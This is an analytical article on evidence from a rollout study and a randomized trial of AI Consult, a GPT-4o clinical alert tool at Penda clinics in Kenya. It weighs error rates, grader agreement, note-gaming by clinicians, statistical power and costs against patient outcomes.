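The rollout study also checked yellow and green replies. Doctors who did not know about AI Consult graded the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment in a sample of visits. Korom and colleagues then compared error rates by the last colour GPT-4o had returned for each part of the visit, including replies that shadow mode had hidden from the clinician.

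| Part of the visit | Errors if last reply was red | Errors if yellow | Errors if green | Agreement between graders (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 33.3% | 22.7% | 14.5% | 0.26 |
| Tests | 29.4% | 32.5% | 30.7% | 0.29 |
| Diagnosis | 46.2% | 35.3% | 20.5% | 0.23 |
| Treatment | 68.1% | 54.0% | 33.6% | 0.22 |

Except for tests, graders found errors more often when the alert colour was more serious. They had not seen the colours, yet they found errors in more than twice as many red diagnoses as green ones. Some of this agreement may arise because thin notes tend to get poor ratings from both doctors and language models, but the colours clearly carry some information.

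The alerts are a weak guide for a single patient. The graders accepted more than half of the diagnoses left in red, and they found errors in one in five of the green diagnoses and a third of the green treatment plans. A clinician who sees a green tick has reason to be somewhat more confident but should not assume the diagnosis or treatment plan is correct.

For tests, the colour of the reply did not indicate whether the clinician had made a mistake. One possible reason is that Penda and the graders defined mistakes differently. Penda instructs GPT-4o to look for both missing and excessive tests. On the graders' scale, only missing tests counted as errors and unnecessary ones got a passing 3 out of 5, so a correct warning about over-testing would look like a false alarm in this comparison. Red replies about tests were also rare. The margin of error around the 29.4% suggests that the sample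 contained only about 70 of them.

Neither reason explains the green replies, in which GPT-4o approved the tests. Graders found an error in 30.7% of those visits, so GPT-4o apparently missed many omissions that these doctors considered important.

### How much the graders agreed with one another

All of these error rates depend on the judgment of doctors who often disagreed. Two doctors independently graded 1,387 of the 5,666 visits in the sample. Korom and colleagues measured their agreement with kappa, which compares the observed agreement with the amount that chance alone would produce:

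kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Statisticians conventionally call the values of 0.22 to 0.29 fair agreement.

Suppose that doctors consider a third of all diagnoses wrong. Two doctors who judged at random at that rate would agree on 56% of visits. With a kappa of 0.23, they would agree on 66%. When one found an error, the other would also find one slightly less than half the time.

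Part of the disagreement comes from the cut-off. The study counted a score of 2 as an error and a score of 3 as acceptable, so two doctors whose scores differed by one point could disagree about whether there was an error. Their scores were within one point of each other in 66% to 78% of cases, depending on the part of the visit. The 108 graders also came from around the world, only 29 of them from Kenya, and doctors trained in different countries order blood counts and prescribe antibiotics differently.

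This disagreement probably makes the colours look less informative than they are, since random grading mistakes tend to shrink real differences between groups. It also makes the 20.5% error rate for diagnoses with green ticks less alarming, because that figure came from single opinions. If the kappa for green diagnoses was about the same as for all diagnoses, two doctors would both have found an error in about 8% of them.

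Korom and colleagues also had two newer OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o3, grade the visits. On treatment, the models' agreement with the doctors (kappa) was about 0.34, compared with 0.22 between two doctors. This doesn't make the models better judges, because a grader with average opinions will tend to agree with a doctor more often than two doctors with their own quirks agree with each other. GPT-4.1 and o3 may also grade notes more generously when a clinician has revised them on the advice of a related model.

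### Alert fatigue and the coaching that followed

Too many useless alerts lead clinicians to click past the useful ones, and Penda set the threshold between yellow and red alerts to prevent this alert fatigue. The median clinician with the tool had 395 visits over 11 weeks in the rollout study. If 35% to 45% of those visits had an early red alert, that clinician still dealt with pop-ups in roughly 140 to 180 visits, on top of the yellow bells.

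At the start of the rollout, 35% to 40% of visits ended with at least one part still in red, and the rate was similar whether or not the clinician could see the alerts. Slow replies and alerts that did not reliably appear contributed to this, and fatigue may have too. Penda's staff reviewed the red alerts, found them generally good, and concluded that they had to persuade clinicians to use them.

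From March 2025, respected colleagues at each clinic, called peer champions, coached the others every week. Clinical leaders presented real cases in which acting on a red alert had improved the patient's care. Penda also told each clinician what share of their visits they left in red and which tenth of clinicians they ranked in, and many were surprised by their ranking.

The share of visits left in red fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% in the comparison group. Penda's engineers had made the alerts faster and more reliable only weeks earlier, so it is impossible to tell how much of the fall came from the coaching. This matters to other clinics that want the tool, because they would get the software fixes with it but not the months of coaching.

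Clinicians also varied around the average. Korom and colleagues ranked them by the share of visits they left in red. That share fell from 20% to zero for the clinician at the 10th percentile, who did better than nine in ten colleagues. For the clinician at the 90th percentile, it rose again towards the end, and Korom and colleagues suspect that such clinicians had stopped engaging with the tool.

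Leaving no visits in red may not be the right target, either. On the trial's figures, about six of every 150 red alerts from GPT-4o contain bad advice. To leave no visits in red, clinicians have to follow that advice too, or reword their notes until the alert clears. Ranking clinicians by visits left in red rewards this and penalizes those who correctly overrule the tool. Penda could fix the incentive by having a senior clinician review a sample of overruled alerts and exclude justified refusals from the score.

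### Learning medicine or learning the tool

Clinicians also began to receive fewer red alerts. The share of visits in which the first check of any part came back red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool, while it stayed between 45% and 50% in the comparison group. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that clinicians had learned from the advice and were avoiding common mistakes before the tool could flag them.

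For treatment alone, the fall was 10 to 15 percentage points. Korom and colleagues calculate from this that clinicians avoided one important initial treatment error for every seven to ten patients. That estimate assumes every red alert identified an important error, but the graders found errors in only 68% of the treatments left in red.

Earlier alerts in the same visit could also explain some of the fall. A clinician who corrects the diagnosis after a warning is more likely to choose the right drug and get a green result on the first treatment check, even without having learned anything lasting. Korom and colleagues answer that first alerts about the history fell too, but the caption of the chart they cite describes the last alerts of each visit. This is probably a copying mistake, since a second chart has the same caption, but it makes their point less certain than they imply. A cleaner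 test would use only the first check on vital signs, because no alert can come before it.

A less flattering explanation is that clinicians learned to write notes that GPT-4o wouldn't flag. The median note from clinicians with the tool grew from about 500 characters at the start of the study to 600 at the end. In the trial, they could copy the tool's suggestions into the record. A clinician who adds "no neck stiffness" after an alert may have asked the patient about it, which improves care, or may have typed it without checking to make the alert go away. The note looks the same either way, and both GPT-4o and the doctors who graded the visits saw only the notes.

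Korom and colleagues raise a version of this concern themselves. They suggest that the OpenAI models may have credited the tool with larger benefits than the doctors did because of Goodhart's law, the tendency of people judged by a number to improve the number at the expense of what it stood for.

Some of the change must be real, because patients of clinicians with the tool spent about 15 US cents less on antibiotics in the trial, which better wording in the notes could not cause. Notes in the rollout's comparison group also grew, from about 400 to 490 characters, although those clinicians saw no alerts and so were not writing to satisfy them. One clinician with the tool mentioned a "ripple effect" on colleagues without it, which suggests that good habits spread through conversation.

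In the rollout, the median visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 minutes without it, and the gap was widest in visits with many replies. Clinicians could have spent the extra time examining patients or typing. In the trial, the median consultation took 11 minutes in both groups.

Penda already has the data for a better test. For visits that ended in green, it could compare the error rates graders found among clinicians who saw the replies and clinicians whose replies stayed hidden. If clinicians were mostly editing their notes to get a green rating, graders should have found more errors in the green visits of those who saw the replies. Korom and colleagues appear to have combined the two groups when they calculated the rates for each colour.

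### What clinicians think of the advice

Njeri finds about half of the advice helpful and little of it wrong. In NPR's report, she compared the tool to a superior who tells her "you could do better there" or "you're doing okay", and said it helps her remember protocols and new guidelines.

The ratings in the software look much better than that. Clinicians could give each reply a thumbs up or thumbs down, and 94.5% of their ratings during the rollout were positive. But they rated only 12.5% of the 155,450 replies. Those who rated a reply may have been unusually pleased, or may have been agreeing with a green tick that added nothing new. Njeri's estimate of about half is one person's impression, but it also covers the replies she didn't rate. The trend is more useful than the average. Negative ratings fell from about 13% in the first two weeks to between 4% and 7% in later weeks, after Penda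 had revised the instructions.

Penda also surveyed clinicians anonymously at the end of the rollout. All 36 respondents who had the tool said it improved the quality of their care, and 75% said the improvement was substantial. 58% were somewhat satisfied with the tool and 42% were very satisfied. Another 21 clinicians with the tool did not respond, and clinicians who had stopped paying attention to it were probably less likely to respond.

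The complaints in the survey are more specific than the praise. One clinician wanted the tool to stop "exaggerating certain conditions that require simple management". Another kept getting red alerts for prescribing injections, even after writing that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down. A third got red alerts for incomplete treatment after giving a single immediate dose. These sound like false alarms, and in the injection case the tool failed to use a fact already in the notes. Other clinicians complained that the advice kept changing during a visit or did not match Kenyan guidelines for meningitis, heart attacks and dangerously high blood pressure.

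Obong'o and colleagues heard similar complaints about guidelines from the 42 Penda staff in their study, who were describing version 1. Staff said its advice on fluids for dehydration and on diabetes drugs differed from the Kenyan protocols. Yet the doctors who reviewed version 1 judged that 99% of its replies followed local guidelines fully or mostly. Both findings can be true, because a clinician who reads many replies a week will soon see one from the other 1%, and a reply that mostly follows the guidelines can still name the wrong drug.

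Trust in version 1 grew with use. Seven interviewees recalled being sceptical or afraid at first, for example of losing their jobs to it, and eight said they had come to use it for learning. Clinicians rated 31% of version 1's replies, and 99.5% of those ratings were positive. The positive share was higher than for version 2, perhaps because people prefer advice they asked for to an interruption.

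### Over-reliance and loss of skill

If clinicians come to trust the tool more, they may also follow it when it is wrong. The most worrying evidence comes from version 1, where Agweyu and colleagues found that 67 of the 115 potentially harmful recommendations (58%) appeared at least partly in the clinician's final notes. By their count, clinicians acted on only 22% of the beneficial advice. That figure seems to include some visits in which the model offered nothing helpful, and without them it would be about 25%.

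The higher percentage for bad advice doesn't show that clinicians preferred it. Some of it only endorsed a wrong test or treatment that the clinician had already chosen, so following it required no change of plan, as good advice usually did. The two percentages also use different standards. Bad advice counted as followed if it appeared in the final notes, but good advice counted only if it reduced a risk to the patient.

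A clinician who continues with a bad plan after the software approves it is also relying on the software too much, but the remedy differs from the one for clinicians who follow every suggestion. Penda would need to make GPT-4o better at flagging bad plans and teach clinicians that its approval is weak evidence that a plan is sound. Some clinicians did resist bad advice. In one version 1 visit, the clinician overrode an unsafe recommendation, made the correct diagnosis and referred the patient.

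Loss of skill would take longer to appear. Obong'o and colleagues did not study dependence on the tool, and they note that little is known about what happens to care when such a tool is taken away. Agweyu and colleagues warn in the trial paper that sustained reliance could erode clinicians' skills. They cite *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025), a study of doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the software, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in the patients or the workload may explain some of the drop.

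AI Consult may carry less of this risk than the colonoscopy software, which highlights growths while the doctor is still looking for them, so the doctor can get used to waiting for the highlight. Penda's clinicians have to write a history or choose a diagnosis before GPT-4o comments on it, so they still practise making the decision. They could become lazy by entering a quick first guess and letting the tool correct it. That would make first checks come back red more often, but they came back red less often during the rollout. This is mildly reassuring, although skills may take longer than 11 weeks to fade.

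The trial may have accidentally created a better test. It began four days after the rollout ended, with a new random assignment of clinical officers. Unless that assignment matched the earlier one, the trial's comparison group included some officers who had just lost a tool they had used for 11 weeks and others who had never had version 2. If the first set wrote better notes and chose better treatments than the second, the learning had lasted; if they did worse, they had come to depend on the alerts. Agweyu and colleagues do not report this comparison, but Penda's records of who had the tool during the rollout should make it possible.

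## Whether the catches made patients healthier

In both large studies, doctors gave better grades to the notes of clinicians who had AI Consult. Neither study found a clear difference in how patients did afterwards, and both were likely to miss one unless it was large.

### Errors and recoveries in the rollout study

For the rollout, Penda randomly assigned the tool to some clinicians within each clinic, so clinicians with and without it worked in the same buildings and saw similar patients. The 108 doctors who graded 5,666 visits for Korom and colleagues found fewer errors in every part of the visit when the clinician had the tool. The main results cover 1 March to 18 April 2025, after Penda had sped up the alerts and started coaching.

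| Part of the visit | Errors without the tool | Errors with the tool | Relative fall (95% interval) | Relative fall after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | 28% | 19% | 31.8% (21.9% to 40.5%) | 25.3% |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10.3% (1.0% to 18.8%) | 9.8% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16.0% (6.9% to 24.2%) | 16.8% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 12.7% (6.8% to 18.3%) | 12.2% |

The error rates are calculated from the published relative reductions and the number of visits needed to avoid one error (18.1 for diagnosis, for example). A 95% interval is the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well. The last column adjusts for differences between clinicians, clinics and patients. After that adjustment, the fall in test errors could be due to chance.

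History-taking improved most and test ordering least. A clinician can improve the history in a note just by typing more, but ordering a test takes more than typing. We would expect this pattern if the notes had improved more than the care, though it doesn't prove that they did.

The figures also include the effect of the coaching, which only clinicians with the tool received. In February, before the coaching began, treatment errors were 4.3% lower with the tool and diagnostic errors 6.4% lower, but both differences could easily be due to chance.

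Korom and colleagues estimate that the tool would prevent diagnostic errors in 22,000 visits a year at Penda and treatment errors in 29,000. Those figures are probably too high, because they apply the study's rates to all 400,000 annual visits. About a third of Penda's visits are of kinds the study left out, such as requests for over-the-counter drugs, where clinicians generally write no notes for the tool to check. With about 250,000 eligible visits a year, the same rates give roughly 14,000 and 18,000.

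Among the patients Penda reached in its follow-up calls, 3.8% of those in the group with the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of those in the group without it. The difference was not statistically significant. The groups had nearly identical rates of unplanned returns to Penda (6.0% with the tool and 6.2% without) and of patients going to another clinic or hospital on their own (3.0% with and 2.9% without).

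Penda reached only about 40% of the patients, so even the small difference in recovery is doubtful. If the patients it didn't reach had done 0.3 percentage points worse with the tool than without it, the two groups would have recovered at the same rate. Korom and colleagues call their analysis of recovery exploratory because of these missing patients.

### The randomized trial

Agweyu and colleagues designed their trial to measure what happened to patients. They randomized 103 clinical officers, 52 with AI Consult and 51 without, and each patient belonged to the group of the officer who saw them. If they had randomized patients instead, officers would have had to switch the tool on and off between visits while still remembering what they had learned from it.

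The officers knew which group they were in, but the patients and the research assistants who phoned them afterwards did not. Two doctors from the expert panel separately read a summary of each reported event, with the patient's group removed, and decided whether it was a treatment failure. If they could not agree, a third doctor decided. A treatment failure could be a return with unresolved symptoms, unplanned care at a higher level, or a safety event such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or a death.

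Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment, the odds ratio was 0.77, with a 95% interval from 0.55 to 1.08, so the data are consistent with anything from a 45% fall in the odds of failure with the tool to an 8% rise. According to the paper's abstract, the tool "did not reduce treatment failure". That is too strong, because although the trial did not show a reduction, it did not rule out a worthwhile one.

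The researchers lost touch with only about 1% of patients, a much smaller share than in the rollout. But 61 of those patients were in the group with the tool and 29 were in the other. If a fifth of them had treatment failures, that would add about 12 failures to the first group and six to the second, which is not trivial when each group has about 100 failures.

The panel also graded the notes from 2,000 visits and tended to give better ratings to those from visits with the tool. The odds ratio for a better rating was 1.74 for the diagnosis (95% interval 1.28 to 2.36), 1.68 for the completeness of the note (1.24 to 2.27) and 1.71 for the treatment plan (1.25 to 2.34). If the panel had approved of 80% of diagnoses without the tool, an odds ratio of 1.74 would mean it approved of about 87% with the tool, not that 74% more diagnoses were right.

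### More failures, but a "23% decrease"

Eight more patients had treatment failures with the tool than without it. In NPR's report, Kim wrote that there was a "23% decrease in treatment failures" that was not statistically significant, which a reader would naturally take to mean that fewer patients had treatment failures with the tool. The University of Birmingham announcement gives only the raw rates, 2.2% with the tool and 2.0% without it, so its readers could get the opposite impression.

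The 23% comes from the adjusted odds ratio, since 0.77 is 23% below 1. The odds are the number of patients with a failure divided by the number without one. The raw odds were 102/4,591 with the tool and 94/4,560 without it, which gives a ratio of 1.08, slightly against the tool. Agweyu and colleagues then used a statistical model that allows each clinic and each clinical officer a different underlying failure rate, and the ratio fell to 0.77. (The adjusted odds ratio for death or hospitalization was also 0.77, but that is a separate result.)

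The adjustment matters because the two groups came from different mixes of clinics. The Zimmerman clinic contributed 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without it, while Pipeline contributed 90 and 585. In the rollout, Penda divided the clinicians within each clinic, but the trial paper doesn't describe any such balancing.

The example below uses the real numbers of patients at those two clinics but invented failure rates. Suppose that without the tool, 4% of patients at Zimmerman and 1% at Pipeline have a treatment failure, and that the tool cuts both rates by a quarter.

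| Clinic | Expected failures without the tool | Expected failures with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Zimmerman | 16.0 of 401 (4%) | 32.6 of 1,088 (3%) |
| Pipeline | 5.9 of 585 (1%) | 0.7 of 90 (0.75%) |
| Both | 21.9 of 986 (2.2%) | 33.3 of 1,178 (2.8%) |

The tool helps at both clinics, yet the combined failure rate is higher with it, because most of the patients treated with it come from the clinic where failures are more common. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Differences between clinical officers can have a similar effect, for example if a few officers with the tool saw many patients and had unusually many failures.

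The adjusted ratio is probably the better estimate, since the imbalance between clinics was large. Agweyu and colleagues used the same kind of adjustment throughout, which makes it less likely that they chose it to improve this result. But the trial had only 196 failures, about 12 per clinic and two per officer, so there was little data for estimating which clinics and officers had higher rates. The estimate also changed direction after adjustment, which is another reason to be less confident in it.

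Two further analyses gave similar results. Adjusting also for details such as the patient's age and the time of the visit lowered the ratio to 0.72 (0.50 to 1.03). In a separate analysis by clinic, the estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics. This kind of model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average, so the 14 estimates are not independent evidence for the tool.

### What a trial of this size could detect

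Statistical power is the chance that a trial will produce a statistically significant result if the treatment has an effect of a given size. Agweyu and colleagues planned the trial to have 80% power to detect a halving of the treatment failure rate, from 2% to 1%.

A standard formula gives the number of patients each group needs:

patients per group = 1.5 × 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

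Here p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates without and with the tool, and 7.85 corresponds to 80% power and the usual 5% threshold for significance. The 1.5 is the trial's allowance for clustering, because patients of the same officer tend to have similar results. As a result, 90 patients seen by one officer provide less information than 90 patients each seen by a different officer.

The table applies this formula to three possible effects. The last column gives the approximate chance that the trial, with the 9,347 patients in its main analysis, would have detected each one.

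| True failure rate without and with the tool | Total patients needed for 80% power | Chance of detection with 9,347 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0% and 1.0% | 6,900 | 90% |
| 2.0% and 1.5% | 32,000 | 33% |
| 2.0% and 1.75% | 139,000 | 11% |

Bilal Mateen told Kim that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. Under the trial's assumptions, that is almost exactly the number needed to detect a fall from 2.0% to 1.75%. The match may be a coincidence, because Kim does not report which outcome or effect Mateen had in mind. The trial paper gives a figure of more than 100,000 patients for detecting modest differences in rarer events such as hospitalization and death.

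A fall to 1.75% is also about what we would expect from the rollout results. Graders found treatment errors in 57% of visits without the tool, but only 2.0% of the trial's comparison patients had a treatment failure. So even if errors caused every failure, only about one in 28 visits with an error led to a failure. The tool reduced treatment errors by 12.7%. If the errors it prevented were as likely to cause failures as the others, failures would fall by the same proportion, from 2.0% to about 1.75%.

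In practice, the failure rate could fall by less, because some failures have nothing to do with errors. Alastair Denniston, a co-author of the trial, notes in the University of Birmingham announcement that many primary care patients have illnesses that clear up without much treatment. The rate could also fall by more if the tool is better at preventing dangerous errors than trivial ones. Halving the failure rate was always a lot to hope for, although the researchers planned the trial before they could have seen the rollout results.

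Agweyu and colleagues partly blame the trial's lack of precision on a lower event rate than they had anticipated. That is puzzling, because they had assumed a rate of 2% in the comparison group and found 2.0%. More likely, the trial could detect only a very large effect.

After the trial's safety board first met, PATH hired two academics to calculate how many more patients the trial would need to study serious adverse events. The researchers and others involved then decided not to extend the trial. Enrolling 139,000 patients at the original pace would have taken almost three and a half years, and GPT-4o would have been long out of date by then.

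### Where the infant would appear in the results

A case like the infant's would hardly affect these numbers. If about 1 in 200 of the 491 children under one in the main analysis had an undiagnosed heart defect, there were two or three such children in the whole trial.

If the boy Njeri saw had been one of them and she had not had the tool, she would have diagnosed a cold and sent him home. The cold would probably have cleared up within a week. When a research assistant phoned on day 14, his mother might well have said he was better, and the trial would have counted the visit as a success. With the tool, Njeri would have referred him to a specialist. A planned referral would presumably not have counted as a failure, so the visit would have been a success in that group too.

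The trial would have recorded a difference only if the infant's heart defect had made him ill, or someone had found it, within those two weeks. Even then, preventing one failure would have lowered the comparison group's failure rate from 2.02% to 2.00%.

Many of the tool's other catches also have benefits that are hard to detect in the patient soon afterwards. Treating a toddler's anaemia helps over months, and avoiding an unneeded antibiotic mostly helps other people, by slowing resistance. Agweyu and colleagues acknowledge that 14 days may be too short to see such benefits.

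Some good advice could raise the trial's treatment failure rate. In the rollout, clinicians with the tool were less likely to leave out patient education and follow-up plans. A mother who knows the signs of dehydration may bring her child back sooner, and if the symptoms persist, the trial could count that visit as a failure. There is little sign of this in the rollout's figures for unplanned returns, but the possibility shows how hard it is to find one outcome that suits every kind of patient.

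### Better notes or better care?

The clearest benefits in both studies are in doctors' ratings of the notes. Clinicians in the trial could copy the tool's suggestions into the record, so the panel may have given some of them credit for sentences GPT-4o wrote. The University of Birmingham says the panel did not know which clinicians had used AI, but copied text may have revealed some of them.

Agweyu and colleagues describe two version 1 visits in which the model's feedback led to a better note, but only one of the patients clearly received different care. That patient was a child with a cough and stomach pain. The model flagged long-standing soiling, and the clinician examined the child for constipation and started laxatives, dietary advice and a toilet routine. The other patient was a 25-year-old woman with a runny nose, and the model flagged anaemia in her blood results. The clinician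 added this to the notes, but the published description does not mention any treatment. A grader could reasonably raise the score for both visits.

A difference in what clinicians did would be more convincing. The trial sampled the care patients received by looking at several common problems, which the researchers call sentinel conditions.

| Measure | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
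| New diagnosis of high blood pressure | 153 of 2,783 (5.5%) | 132 of 2,799 (4.7%) |
| Treatment started after that diagnosis | 36 of 153 (24%) | 23 of 132 (17%) |
| Classified as at risk of type 2 diabetes | 1,578 of 2,896 (54%) | 1,447 of 2,904 (50%) |
| At-risk patients tested for diabetes | 92 of 1,578 (5.8%) | 74 of 1,447 (5.1%) |
| Malaria drug without a positive test | 7 of 29 (24%) | 6 of 30 (20%) |
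| Eligible children referred to a nutritionist | 35 of 120 (29%) | 44 of 130 (34%) |

Only the difference in diabetes risk was statistically significant, and with this many comparisons, one could easily be significant by chance. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the tool identified some of these patients as already having diabetes, which moved them out of the at-risk category. The published counts offer little support for this. The gap is about 135 patients, but only 32 patients with the tool and 33 without it were recorded as diagnosed with diabetes. The explanation works only if those counts leave out people whose diabetes was already known.

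The low rate of diabetes testing seems more important than the difference between the groups. Clinicians with the tool tested only 74 of the 1,447 patients classified as at risk. If AI Consult was prompting them to test the rest, it had little effect. The low rate of treatment for high blood pressure is easier to defend, because clinicians often confirm a high reading on another day before starting drugs.

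These results don't show that the tool improved notes without improving care, because several of the groups are small and the conditions cover only part of what Penda treats. Agweyu and colleagues maintain that there is strong evidence the tool improved both, citing the panel's ratings of diagnoses and treatment plans. They add that patients' outcomes depend on much more than what happens in the clinic, and that small improvements in care may eventually add up to better health.

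That last step relies on a standard theory in health research that better processes lead to better outcomes. This is often true, but the ratings can't be evidence for it here, because the doctors were grading notes that the tool had helped to write. The lower spending on antibiotics is better evidence that clinicians changed what they did.

### Money and minutes

Antibiotic spending in the trial averaged $3.71 per patient with the tool and $3.85 without it, a difference of 15 cents after adjustment (95% interval 4 to 25 cents). If that estimate is right, the saving was nearly four times the model's cost of 4 cents per patient. At 250,000 visits a year, Penda would pay OpenAI about $10,000, and antibiotic spending would fall by about $37,500.

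The saving on drugs needs confirming, because Agweyu and colleagues decided to compare drug costs only after the trial and spending was similar in almost every other drug category. They suggest that clinicians may have chosen cheaper antibiotics rather than prescribing fewer. Patients and insurers would presumably keep most of the saving, while Penda, which runs its own pharmacies, would pay for the model and earn less from drug sales.

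The 4 cents also excludes the cost of the engineers, the internet connection and the staff who maintain the prompts. Penda and its software supplier charge outsiders $700 to set up a demonstration version and up to $500 a month to host it, which gives some idea of the costs beyond the model. A clinic would probably also have to pay for coaching to get the rollout's results.

Clinicians' time could cost far more than any of this. In the rollout, the median visit was 3.4 minutes longer with the tool. If each of 250,000 visits took that much longer, clinicians would spend about 14,000 more hours a year on them, the work of roughly seven full-time clinicians. Penda employs just over 100 clinical officers, and patients already wait in its busy clinics.

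In the trial, by contrast, the median consultation took 11 minutes in both groups. The middle half ran from 8 to 17 minutes with the tool and from 7 to 17 without it. The studies may have measured time differently, since Korom and colleagues report "attending time" from the EMR and Agweyu and colleagues report consultation time. Penda also fixed the slow replies during the rollout, and many officers had had weeks of practice with the alerts by the time of the trial.

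A less welcome explanation is that officers in the trial may have saved time by doing less about the alerts. The rollout's coaches pressed clinicians to resolve every red alert, whereas the trial added no incentives to use the tool. In the rollout, visits with many replies accounted for most of the extra minutes, and the tool reduced treatment errors most in those visits. Clinics may have to choose between quick visits and thorough use of the advice.

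Patients seemed similarly satisfied whether or not their clinician had AI Consult. In same-day interviews with 826 of them, the median satisfaction score was 4 out of 5 in both groups, and 95% said the consultation was the right length.

### Other limits of the trial

Officers in the two groups worked side by side and could pass on what they had learned from the tool. Some officers in the comparison group may also have used the tool during the rollout. Both would make the groups more alike and hide some of the benefit.

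The trial also missed many of the patients for whom an alert might matter most. It excluded anyone who needed emergency treatment or referral on arrival. Only 356 of the 9,347 visits took place at night and 561 at a weekend, although the clinics are always open. Clinicians on a night shift may be more tired and have fewer colleagues to ask, so a second check could help more then. The researchers found no sign that the effect differed by time of day, but with so few night visits they could have detected only a very large difference.

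Penda is also an unusual test site because it is a private urban network that already audits its clinicians and gives them feedback. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that this left less room for improvement, and that clinics with weaker care might benefit more. But those clinics may also lack the reliable internet connection, laboratory or drugs that clinicians need to receive an alert and act on it. The trial can't show which effect would be larger.

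### What outsiders have said

Jonathan Chen, a Stanford professor of medicine and biomedical data science who was not involved in the trial, told Kim that the trial was important because it went beyond simulated tests. Chen is most excited about access to care, which the trial did not study. A future tool might talk to patients itself, or draft the notes so that clinicians could see more patients. AI Consult does neither, and it made visits longer in the rollout.

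A summary of the trial for practising clinicians, epocrates' *AI decision support sharpens primary care notes, treatment plans* (2026), is more guarded. It reasonably concludes that AI support can improve notes and treatment planning, but that readers should not count on short-term gains for patients.

*Editor's Pick*, from the University of California, San Francisco, gives a more favourable account of the rollout study and concludes that the tool reduced errors "without workflow disruption". This is hard to reconcile with the longer visits, or with the coaching Penda needed to persuade some clinicians to write their notes during the visit instead of afterwards.

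Before the trial results came out, Nicholas Okumu, the Kenyan surgeon who called for continued oversight in Kim's report, warned of "premature celebration" in *Africa's AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully* (Okumu, 2026). He was writing after the publicity for the rollout study, which he contrasted with a second study of the tool, presumably the safety review of version 1 that had appeared nine days earlier. If so, the contrast is partly due to Penda rebuilding the tool in between. But his warning has held up well, since the trial found better notes and no clear benefit to patients.

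Mateen called the results "reassuring but also sobering" in the University of Birmingham announcement, and told Kim that he is working to bring the tool to health systems around the world. Its low price and the lack of any clear sign of harm are reasonable grounds for doing so. But once every clinician in a network has the tool, no comparison group remains. A health system could avoid this by giving it to a random half of its clinics first and tracking hospital admissions and deaths in both halves. If the records already exist, this would be much cheaper than phoning 139,000 patients.

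Agweyu and colleagues call for larger studies but do not announce one. By June 2027, they plan to release the notes, the tool's replies and the panel's scores for the 2,000 graded visits, with identifying details removed. Other researchers could then measure how much of the tool's wording clinicians copied, and have new graders score the notes without the copied passages.
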